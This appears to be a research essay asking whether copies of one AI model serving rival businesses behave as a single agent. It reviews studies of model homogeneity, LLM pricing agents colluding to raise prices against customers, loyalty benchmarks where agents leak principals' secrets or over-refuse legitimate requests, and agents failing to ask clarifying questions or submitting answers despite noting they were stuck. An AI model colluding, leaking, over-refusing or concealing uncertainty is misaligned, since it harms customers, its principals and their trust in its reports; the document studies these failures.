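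Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe this as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tried a stricter comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They examined pairs of answers from the original study's 43 models that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

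The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers dealt with the same subject in much the same style. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues separated the ideas. In one of the original tests, which used a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of all pairs from the same request exceeded 0.8. So there is still an effect, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The lowest similarity between different models, 0.71, is about the same as for answers that share a subject but no idea.

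The uniformity is easier to see by counting ideas than by measuring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the answers included a river. Among answers that offered only one metaphor, the share was 85.1 per cent, so two of these picked at random would both use a river about 72 per cent of the time. Rivers were even more common in the original study's answers, at 90.2 per cent. The critics dispute how Jiang and colleagues measured and described the uniformity, but agree that these answers concentrate on one idea.

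Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Over all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified. Prompts that asked for something more original reduced this to about 35 per cent, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results as a baseline.

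Even if people were just as repetitive, models would differ from them in a way that matters to rivals, because one of two human copywriters with the same habit could grow tired of rivers. The copy of the model working for the expensive coat shop has no more reason than the cheap shop's copy to avoid the phrase everyone else is using, unless its instructions or files provide one.

### Choices that affect people's interests

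Most of these choices concern technique or style. A return period also determines who bears a cost, and a model that is consistent in its technical habits may not be as consistent about whose interests should come first.

The comparison of Claude Code with Codex includes a possible conflict of interest, because each agent could recommend a product its maker had acquired. Anthropic bought Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in December 2025, and OpenAI acquired Statsig, a feature-flag service. Claude recommended Bun as its first choice in 63 per cent of the relevant answers, and Codex did so in 13 per cent. Codex recommended Statsig in 27 per cent, while Claude mentioned Statsig in 28 per cent of its answers but never made it the first choice.

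If a model recommended its developer's products to every customer for the developer's benefit, its copies would share an aim that had nothing to do with their principals. Ong says the data cannot establish such a motive, because familiarity with a product or the amount of documentation about it could lead to the same recommendations. The dates also make this motive less likely in Bun's case. According to Amplifying, the training data of Opus 4.6 end in August 2025, about four months before Anthropic bought Bun, so the model could not have learned of the connection from those data. Later instructions to the agent might still have influenced its choices. The comparison also includes only 30 answers from each agent.

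Security settings affect third parties more directly, since an app's users can lose their data if an agent chooses badly. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web app without specifying the security defaults, then ran 33 attacks against the finished code. They attribute the headline scores mostly to the framework, the ready-made code that each project was built on. Security flaws that seem to come from the model may thus come partly from the framework, and two agents could produce equally insecure apps because they started from the same one.

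Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. The scores given by language models and by reward models, which score answers during training, matched people's average ratings less closely where people disagreed most and where they rated the answers about equally. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models can rate one answer well above another that people like just as much, and so teach a model to overvalue the first.

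This would explain how copies come to share a default on a question where their principals differ. Training would turn a choice that ought to depend on the person into one that usually comes out the same way. But the drop in correspondence is partly statistical. When people rate a set of answers about equally, any score has little variation to predict, so the correlation falls even if the scores are sensible. People's preferences between pieces of text are also quite different from a shop owner's views on refunds.

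Agreement between copies is therefore not enough to show that they share a value. Copies of Claude agreed almost perfectly about package managers, yet their choice still changed with the wording. The tendency to write custom code is a better candidate for a stable disposition, because it appears in many categories and in two models, but it could also be a shared guess about what owners want. Every project in the study was new and had no stated budget or history, and most owners of such projects may want a small piece of code that is easy to replace.

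Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving Fable the same requests, along with files showing that the company prefers to pay for services because it has nobody to maintain its own code. If Fable then bought more products, its habit of building was mostly a guess about what owners want. If it kept writing its own caches and login systems at the same rate, the copies would have a disposition that overrides good evidence about what their principal wants.

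## What shared defaults do when copies serve rivals

If copies of a model pick the same database for two unrelated projects, neither owner loses anything. Rivals are different, because what one coat shop earns at a given price depends on what the other charges. When their agents make the same choice, the owners and their customers may gain or lose.

### Choosing alike without communicating

Two friends without phones who lose each other in a large railway station will probably both go to the clock. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. People can coordinate on it without communicating because it stands out and each expects the other to notice that.

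Copies of a model that share a default will each choose the same number without considering each other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had language models set prices for four competing sellers. In the first round, each agent had the number of sellers, the unit cost of 1.00 and the allowed price range of 0 to 5, but no information about demand. Gemini opened at 3.00 in all 220 of its trials, and Claude at 2.50 in all 220 of its trials. Copies of the other two models agreed much less. DeepSeek's opening prices averaged 2.74 and GPT's 1.87, both with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

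Claude's figure is the middle of the permitted range, so it may come more from the wording of the instructions than from any estimate of the market. All the agents also had the same instructions, apart from the letter naming their firm, so the trials can't show whether copies given different instructions by their owners would open with similar figures.

Whether a shared choice hurts the owners depends on what they are competing over. If they compete on price, both may gain when their copies set the same high price, while customers pay more. The owners lose if the price is so high that hardly anyone buys, or if one of them wanted to undercut the other.

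A shared default is dangerous in bidding because a rival can predict the bid. Suppose both shops make sealed bids for a bankrupt retailer's coats. Both copies value the coats at $10,000 and by default bid 90 per cent of the value. They tie at $9,000, and chance decides who wins. An owner who knew about the default could bid $9,001 and win every time.

Predictability also matters in bargaining. A supplier that wants to raise its prices could run its own copy of the shop's model, give it a plausible version of the shop's brief, and test how large an increase it accepts, which the supplier couldn't do with a human buyer. The test is reliable only to the extent that the model's defaults determine the answer, because the supplier's copy doesn't have the shop's accounts.

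Some evidence suggests that sellers can exploit this kind of predictability. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso, who found that shopping platforms and sellers can independently learn strategies that exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The agents' principals, the consumers, lose as a result.

### Experiments with competing sellers

Economists already knew that simpler pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, but those programs need long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) asked whether language models would do the same straight away.

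Two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for one of two competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent could see both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It could also read notes it had written for itself. It did not know how demand worked or whether its competitor was a computer. Its instructions were as broad as the coat shops' order. Its top priority was to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and nothing in the instructions suggested cooperating with the competitor or punishing it.

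The *competitive price* is the one at which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of both firms would charge. With a unit cost of 1, they are about 1.47 and 1.93 in this market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and sometimes even above the monopoly price.

Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first set told the agent to explore many strategies but to avoid actions that would undermine profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive strategies and mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's typically sells more. The first set led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, agents given the first set also answered that a lower price would usually sell more, so a lack of information doesn't explain their higher prices.

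The agents' notes contain a possible reason: of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set the next price. The resulting prices were substantially higher. On average, agents also responded to a competitor's price cut by lowering their own prices over several rounds, which gives a competitor a reason not to cut.

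These data come from December 2023 and January 2024, when GPT-4 was among the best models available. In the 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that the findings also hold for GPT-5.2 and for firms that use different kinds of pricing agents. They found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays what it bid.

Both firms earned more than they would have under competition, which is what their principals had asked for. The customers, who were not principals, paid the higher prices. A copy that secretly favoured customers would have cut its prices. So an agent can collude in this way and remain loyal, at least as long as its owner stays out of legal trouble. In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

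The effect of the wording is also evidence against the agents having a fixed aim of keeping prices high, but it shows how much a shared default can depend on a phrase that an owner would hardly think about.

### One model against a mixture

If copies collude because they are copies, prices should be higher when all sellers use the same model than when they use different ones. *Institutional AI* tested this with pairs of firms that chose quantities instead of prices. As Lee summarises the results, two copies of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash colluded about as much as pairs that combined two of these models. Forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did.

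Lee's own experiment used four sellers and more combinations of models. All four sellers ran on one model, two ran on each of two models, or each ran on a different model. The models were each company's cheapest (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning off or at its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time.

A product with price *p* gets a weight of e^(4(2 − *p*)), buying nothing gets a weight of 1, and each option's share of the simulated customers is its weight divided by the total. Under this rule, the competitive price is 1.33, at which each seller earns 0.08 per round, and the monopoly price is 2.05, at which each earns 0.20. Lee measures collusion by where the average profit falls on a scale from 0.08 (0 per cent) to 0.20 (100 per cent).

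| Agents | Collusion | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 |
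| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets where all agents used the same model. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude. The choice of models mattered more than whether they were all the same. Gemini started with high prices and soon almost stopped adjusting them, so markets tended to settle at a higher level when it took part. GPT never settled, and two GPT agents were enough to keep most markets from settling.

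The market with one agent from each company came close to the competitive outcome. Either the variety of models or the presence of GPT could have protected customers there, since most markets with GPT had low collusion scores. Lee did not test a mixture of only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, which would help to separate the two explanations. The differences between individual mixtures and their one-model counterparts are also uncertain. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for the fully mixed market was significant, and only on one of two tests.

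In some of the one-model markets, a shared guess hurt every principal. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all the agents stayed at their opening price of 3.00. Under the customers' rule, only about 7 per cent of customers buy anything when all four products cost that much, so each seller earns about 0.034 per round, less than half of what it would earn under ordinary competition. Any of the agents could have earned far more by cutting its price, but in their notes they described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. An agent that saw the other three at 3.00 may have taken this as confirmation, although all four had started from the same default.

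In mixed markets, a shared default could cost some principals money and benefit others. DeepSeek agents charged 1.79 on average when they competed with Gemini agents, who charged 1.85. The difference moved profit from Gemini's principals to DeepSeek's, and it lasted because Gemini rarely responded. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut it, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 18 per cent of the time. An owner would probably call this carelessness. It is hard to see it as solidarity among copies, since it benefited a different company's model.

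Copies of one model did not always reach the same result either. About half of the all-DeepSeek markets settled near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2. The weights and instructions were the same, so chance early in the run must have caused the difference. Within a settled market, the four prices were typically identical to the cent, partly because every agent could see what the others had charged.

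### What would reveal a shared aim

We can't tell from high prices whether an agent gives any weight to its rivals' interests. Suppose an agent maximises its own shop's profit plus λ times the total profit of the other shops. It serves only its own shop if λ is 0, and behaves as a single owner of all the shops would if λ is 1.

Suppose all four sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price and earn 0.20 each. If one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises by 0.14 to 0.34, while each rival's falls by 0.12 to 0.08, a combined loss of 0.36. The agent should therefore make this cut if 0.14 is greater than 0.36λ, which means λ is below about 0.4.

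But in a continuing market, even an agent with a λ of 0 might refuse the cut because it expects the others to retaliate. A better test would be to tell the agent that this is the last round and that the other three have already fixed their prices at 2.05. Nobody could then retaliate, so an agent whose owner wants only profit should cut its price.

The rivals' prices have to be fixed and visible because copies have another possible reason not to cut their prices. Suppose each agent knows that the other three are copies and expects them to choose as it does. Each earns 0.20 if all four hold their price, and about 0.12 if all four cut to 1.50. An agent could then reason that holding is better for its own principal, even in the last round. This reasoning doesn't require any concern for the rivals, though decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence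 of the others' choices. The reasoning no longer applies once the agent can see that the others' prices won't change.

One agent's refusal to cut its price would still be weak evidence, since it might just be repeating its previous price. The test needs two principals who have clearly asked for different things. Suppose the cheap shop's owner says she wants to win customers with lower prices, and the expensive shop's owner says she wants to protect her margins.

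| What guides the copies | Cheap shop's copy | Expensive shop's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Each owner's wishes | Cuts | Holds |
| An aim of favouring customers | Cuts | Cuts, against its owner's wishes |
| An aim of favouring sellers in general | Holds, against its owner's wishes | Holds |
| An aim of favouring copies of itself | Holds if the rival uses a copy, otherwise cuts | Holds |

Someone watching only one shop could mistake any of these aims for loyalty. For the last row, the researchers would also have to change the rival's model, tell the agent which model it faces, and keep everything else the same.

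The market experiments bear on that row only indirectly. If copies favoured one another, they should collude more with each other than different models do, and neither *Institutional AI* nor Lee found this in general. But the instructions in Lee's experiment did not mention that the other sellers were AI models, let alone which ones, so the agents had little way to recognise copies and a preference for them could have stayed hidden. Collusion also made money for the principals in many of these markets, so it did not test whether an agent would sacrifice its principal's interests.

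### Loyalty under pressure

Two benchmarks test whether agents give up their principals' interests, though neither was designed to find a shared aim. The first, PrincipalBench from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, has 75 tasks. In one, a woman selling her car wants $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and she tells the agent not to reveal that minimum. A buyer then presses the agent for it. Some tasks check for the opposite failure. In one, a baker asks the agent to share a sourdough recipe with a colleague, and the agent fails if it refuses.

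Nine of the 13 models had average failure rates below 20 per cent on the 36 core tasks. The other four were GLM-4.6 (46 per cent), GPT-5-mini (54), GPT-5 (71) and Qwen3.5-27B (75). The last three failed mainly by refusing too much. Together, they neglected a legitimate request in 67 per cent of conversations and leaked information in only 3 per cent. The nine better models neglected a legitimate request in 14 per cent and leaked information in 12 per cent.

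The researchers then wrote a loyalty prompt with seven rules. For example, the agent should treat the other party as a stranger whose claims it cannot verify, and should refuse without naming what it is withholding. In single runs, the prompt cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 per cent but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44 to 76 per cent. It made little difference to Claude-Sonnet, which failed 19 per cent of the time without the prompt and 22 per cent with it. The rate was 17 per cent when a label on each message also told the agent whether it was talking to its principal. Claude-Sonnet's overall rate of 19.4 per cent is the average across these three conditions.

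To make two small open models loyal without a special prompt, the researchers tried *distillation*, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The teacher was a larger model with the loyalty prompt. At each step of the student's own answers, training moved the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. It did this by reducing the sum of p(log p − log q) over the teacher's 20 most likely tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. This sum is zero when the two models' probabilities match.

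Distillation lowered the Qwen student's average number of failures from 47.8 to 39.2 out of 108, according to the main AI judge, but a second judge found almost no change, from 42.6 to 41.4. More training rounds mostly replaced one kind of failure with another, and more data didn't help, so the paper concludes that this trade-off is a structural limit.

These failures show that a model can act against its principal's interests even when it knows what the principal wants, since the briefings state explicitly what to withhold. But the failures don't serve a common goal. Refusing to share a bread recipe benefits nobody, while a leak benefits whoever happens to be on the other side. If the two coat shops negotiated with each other, the same weakness might lead the cheap shop's copy to leak to the expensive shop and the expensive shop's copy to leak to the cheap one.

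### Training agents to protect their principals

The other benchmark, from *Loyal Agents*, comes closer to testing a decision that instructions leave open. Its 10,298 cases include negotiations, complaints, applications and purchases, and the users' requests don't indicate which facts to keep private. The agent's general instructions forbid it to reveal private information that could give the other side an advantage, but it has to work out which facts that covers. A tenant's agent, for instance, has to realise that the landlord shouldn't learn the tenant's maximum budget.

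About two thirds of the cases measure leaks. A second AI model, the opponent, reads the agent's reply and tries to infer the principal's private facts, and a judge scores how much of each fact it recovered. Each fact has a weight from 1 to 3. If three facts have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the opponent recovers none of the first, all of the second and a third of the last, the leakage is (2 + 0.33) ÷ 6, or 39 per cent. The remaining cases test whether false endorsements, invented urgency and similar tactics can change the agent's decision.

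Training uses these scores as rewards. The model writes eight replies to the same request, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. In the cases about leaks, the reward is the reply's usefulness minus half the leakage, so an agent that says nothing useful cannot score well.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after training | Usefulness before training | Usefulness after training |
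|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 per cent leakage and GPT-5.5 had 19 per cent, both without this training. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the opponent used in training, the trained Qwen and Llama models kept more than 80 per cent of their reduction in leakage.

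Training also improved the Qwen model's results on PrincipalBench, where its overall failure rate fell from 41.7 to 12 per cent. Neglected requests fell from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent of cases, and leaks fell slightly, from 12 to 10.2 per cent. This weakens the claim of a structural limit, because one training method improved both sides of the trade-off. It doesn't refute the claim, since the nine better models in the original test already performed about as well.

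Most of the trained models' remaining leaks happened when an agent made a legitimate request and then added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. This looks like a shared habit of thoroughness, or a poor guess about what helps the principal, and training could reduce it without giving the model a new loyalty. Neither benchmark compares opponents that are copies of the agent with opponents that aren't, or tests whether copies serving rival principals fail in ways that favour the same end.

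### From similar choices to a single agent

Two agents can be very similar without being one agent, as when a chess program plays against itself. Both sides run the same code, favour the same openings and misjudge the same positions. But the program's goal depends on which side it is playing, so each side tries to checkmate the other, and a move that helps White hurts Black.

Similarity isn't necessary for collusion either. Two human managers with nothing in common can form a cartel, and Lee's most collusive market combined models from two companies.

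The copies could justifiably be called one agent if they pursued a common end even when doing so harmed their principals' interests. How much harm they would accept also matters. If that end only breaks ties, for example by leading each copy to choose the kinder of two equally profitable refund policies, the shop owners still have two agents in practice. But if the copies would sacrifice a tenth of each shop's profit for it, against the owners' known wishes, the owners would have good reason to say that their agents work for someone else.

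A defender of the argument can reply that rivals may be harmed whether or not their copies share a goal. The four sellers at 3.00 lost more than half of their competitive profit because of a price that benefited nobody. The supplier who rehearses against a copy of the shop's agent gains an advantage without any help from the agent. Customers can also end up worse off than under an actual cartel. In Lee's all-Gemini markets they did, on average, because the runs that froze at 3.00 cost them so much.

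This reply is correct and gives owners and competition authorities a good reason to care about shared defaults. But it supports only the weaker conclusion, that rivals depend on the same estimates. The sellers at 3.00 had four agents, each trying to make money for its own firm and failing in the same way, rather than one agent pursuing its own goal.

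## Asking the principal

A shop owner can tell her agent in one sentence what it would otherwise have to estimate from an old email. If both copies ask about the return period, the cheap shop's owner answers 15 days and the expensive shop's owner answers 50. The copies' choices then differ by 35 days instead of 3.5, although the model and its defaults haven't changed. A *clarification*, a question the agent asks its principal before or during the work, is therefore the most direct way to counter shared defaults. But answering it uses some of the time the principal hoped to save by delegating.

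### When a question is worth asking

According to decision theory, an agent should ask when the expected loss that the answer would prevent is greater than the burden of interrupting. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, which compare what they expect to gain from a question with the mental effort it demands of the user. A fixed confidence threshold ignores the stakes. An agent that asks whenever it is less than 80 per cent sure would interrupt the owner as readily about the colour of a banner as about her refund policy.

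For the return period, the weighted guess described earlier leaves an average squared error of (1 − w) × 100, where 100 is the variance among owners. The error is 90 squared days with the poor sign (w = 0.1) and 20 with the good one (w = 0.8). Suppose each squared day of error costs the shop €0.50 over the winter, an interruption costs the owner €20 in time and concentration, and a clear answer removes the whole error. An answer is then worth €45 with the poor sign, so the copy should ask, but only €10 with the good one, so it should go ahead without asking. The value of an answer equals the cost of the interruption when w is 0.6, which corresponds to noise of about 8 days in the sign.

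Owners sometimes reply without much thought. If the owner's answer then has noise of 5 days, it is worth about €35 with the poor sign and €4 with the good one. The copy should still ask in the same situation, but it gains less by asking.

The rule also depends on the agent's own estimate of how wrong it might be. The agent that assumed owners' wishes have a standard deviation of 3 days instead of 10 relies on its default and, because of the same false belief, sees no point in asking. Given the poor sign, it expects an error of about 9 squared days, or €4.50, so it doesn't ask. Its actual expected error is about 98 squared days, or €49.

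A copy with an aim of its own might skip questions when it expects an answer that conflicts with that aim. Researchers could look for this by comparing how often the copy asks across decisions with equal amounts at stake. A copy that favours customers should ask less often when its default is generous to them than when its default is strict.

### What agents do when a detail is missing

*LHAW* tests whether agents ask when they should. Its researchers started with tasks that agents could at least partly complete and removed details from the instructions. A language model first divided the instructions into separate pieces of information. It scored each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely its removal was to cause failure, and again for how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers multiplied the first score by one minus the second to find details that were both important and hard to guess,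 and deleted one or two at a time. They sorted the missing information into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as success | "Write the summary", without saying for whom |
| Constraint | A limit, threshold or method | "List top customers", without saying how to rank them |
| Input | Which file, system or data to use | "Use the latest dataset", without saying where it is |
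| Context | Background knowledge or the meaning of a term | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

The researchers then ran agents several times on each altered task and classified the tasks by the results. In 121 of the 285 tasks they released, every run failed without the missing detail. In 94, the results varied between runs and at least one run succeeded. In the other 70, the agents reliably filled the gap correctly. The researchers chose this mixture, so it doesn't show how often each kind of gap occurs in ordinary instructions.

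The 94 variants with different endings suggest that a model doesn't have one fixed default for every gap. The 70 correctly filled gaps show that a missing instruction often does no harm. But the researchers excluded cases in which every run did the same wrong thing because the shortened instruction still made sense. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent has no reason to suspect anything is missing. The coat shops' order is closer to these excluded cases, because a copy could set a return period without noticing a gap.

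The main results come from five models from late 2025. A task counted as a success if at least one of three runs completed it. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all the original tasks but only 47 per cent of the altered ones. When it could ask a simulated user questions, its success rate rose to 78 per cent. The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question and, in brackets, the percentage-point change in its success rate.

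| Model | Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Code repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% (+32) | 87% (+6.5) | 81% (+22) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% (+31) | 48% (+7.1) | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% (+32) | 79% (+5.9) | 11% (0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% (+26) | 18% (+4.8) | 12% (+4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% (+21) | 32% (+4.2) | 0% (−1) |

How often a model asks depends heavily on the task. Sonnet asked in most of its runs on tool use and office work but in only 11 per cent on code repair. A model that asks more doesn't always gain more. On tool use, Sonnet asked less often than GPT-5.2 but gained as much.

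An AI judge looked for faults in the MCP-Atlas runs in which the agent asked questions. The most common fault was putting several questions in one message. The judge also found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of these runs and misinterpreted the user's reply in 30 per cent. So an owner may spend time answering and still not get what she asked for.

The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When its instructions described a user waiting in a live session to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs and its average score for partial progress was 64.9 per cent. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and averaged 56 per cent. An owner can therefore influence the trade-off with a sentence about her availability, but if she exaggerates how busy she is, the copy will settle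 more decisions by default.

### Gaps that appear during the work

An attentive agent could notice some of *LHAW*'s gaps before it starts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), most gaps are designed to become apparent only during the work. Its 300 tasks, half of them software repairs and half database queries, contain 1,131 gaps in total. One task is to find the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another is about schools in northern California, but the schools it names are in the south. A simulated colleague supplies a missing detail if the agent asks about it, and replies to any other question that it is irrelevant.

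To check that finding the gaps required exploration, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks without access to the databases. It asked about 11 per cent of the gaps, compared with 61 per cent when it could explore. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these gaps.

| Task and model | Success with full information | Success when it could ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
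|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Databases: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Databases: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |

These success rates again count the best of three runs. They are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task to pass, and the database tasks have about four gaps each. If an agent has an independent 61 per cent chance of finding each gap, it finds all four in only 14 per cent of runs. Its chance of finding all four in at least one of three runs is about 36 per cent, close to Opus's actual 39 per cent. Trinh and colleagues also removed any task that agents could pass by guessing, so the drop would be smaller in ordinary work, where agents guess some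 gaps correctly.

The software results matter more for the argument about shared defaults. No model asked about even half of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues explain that models have learned a great deal about general engineering practice, so they guess confidently from common patterns. Gaps in database queries are easier to recognise because they often concern one organisation's own definitions. If this explanation is right, agents ask least where training has given them the strongest defaults.

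The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Opus did so more often but did not always act on it. In 45 per cent of one class of its failures on the database tasks, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. According to Trinh and colleagues, each model family's pattern was stable enough across the two kinds of task to be a property of the model. If two rival shops use the same model, their agents may therefore leave the same questions unasked.

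Earlier work on code had similar results. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones, although interacting with a user improved their performance on incomplete ones by up to 74 per cent. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers 700 underspecified software tasks, reports that performance often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on users grows.

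Training can improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but the gains were smaller than from training on the same kind of task.

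Newer models score much higher on the benchmark. In May, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) still put the best success rate with questions at around 30 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 led an early ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 27.67 per cent across both kinds of task. A later Scale Labs ranking gives 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.89 for MuseSpark 1.3 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra.

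If both rankings use the same measure, models have become much better at noticing gaps, or at least the gaps in this benchmark. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers can train on them or on similar ones. Agents in the benchmark are also told that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that they should ask about whatever they can't resolve. A shop owner's order may not include such instructions. Still, the low scores from the spring no longer describe the best models.

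### When the answer comes too late

An answer is worth less once the agent has built on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

value of the answer now ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C)

C is the *commitment*, defined as the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Read literally, this definition makes C equal to 1 if the agent's first action depends on that information, so the answer would already be worthless after one action. The limit makes more sense if C is the share of all the dependent work that the agent has already done.

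On that reading, suppose an answer about the return period is worth €45 at the start, but before asking, the copy publishes the policy, prints it on packing slips and promises it to customers. Once it has done 60 per cent of the work that depends on the period, the answer is worth at most €18, less than the €20 cost of asking. This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its work. If it can, a late answer stays useful for longer, which gives agents another reason to prefer reversible actions.

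To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues prevented agents from asking questions on 84 of *LHAW*'s altered tasks. Instead, the researchers inserted a message with the missing detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions the model typically needed with full instructions. The table gives the average probability that at least one of three runs succeeded, with the number of task and model combinations in brackets.

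| Missing information | Known from the start | Told at 10% | Told at 50% | Told at 70% | Told at 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use (18) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool use (28) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, code repair (21) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Goal, office work (65) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

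In the tool-use tasks, a message about the goal restored nearly all of the lost performance if it came early, but made no difference by the time the run was 70 per cent complete. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can find some of it by exploring.

But the steep decline appears in only one of the three tests, with 18 combinations. In code repair, agents still did much better when they learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through the run than when they never did. This contradicts the paper's general claim that information given after the midpoint is worse than none, though some of the repairs took only one action, so all five messages came at the same moment. In office work, agents usually failed even with full information, so timing could make little difference. Asking about the goal first is still sensible, but how quickly the answer loses value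 depends on the work.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide whether to ask questions in 100 sessions of office work each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, with its first question coming on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, typically halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On *LHAW*'s version of the office tasks, the same models asked in 87, 79 and 32 per cent of runs respectively. The order is the same, but the rates differ so much that they evidently depend on the tasks and the set-up as well as on the model.

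### Questions in ordinary use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from Claude Code of how often people and agents consult each other at work, which tests with simulated users can't show. The median stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat.

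People also approve fewer actions one by one as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Watching works only if the user notices a wrong choice in time, so the agent's own questions become more important.

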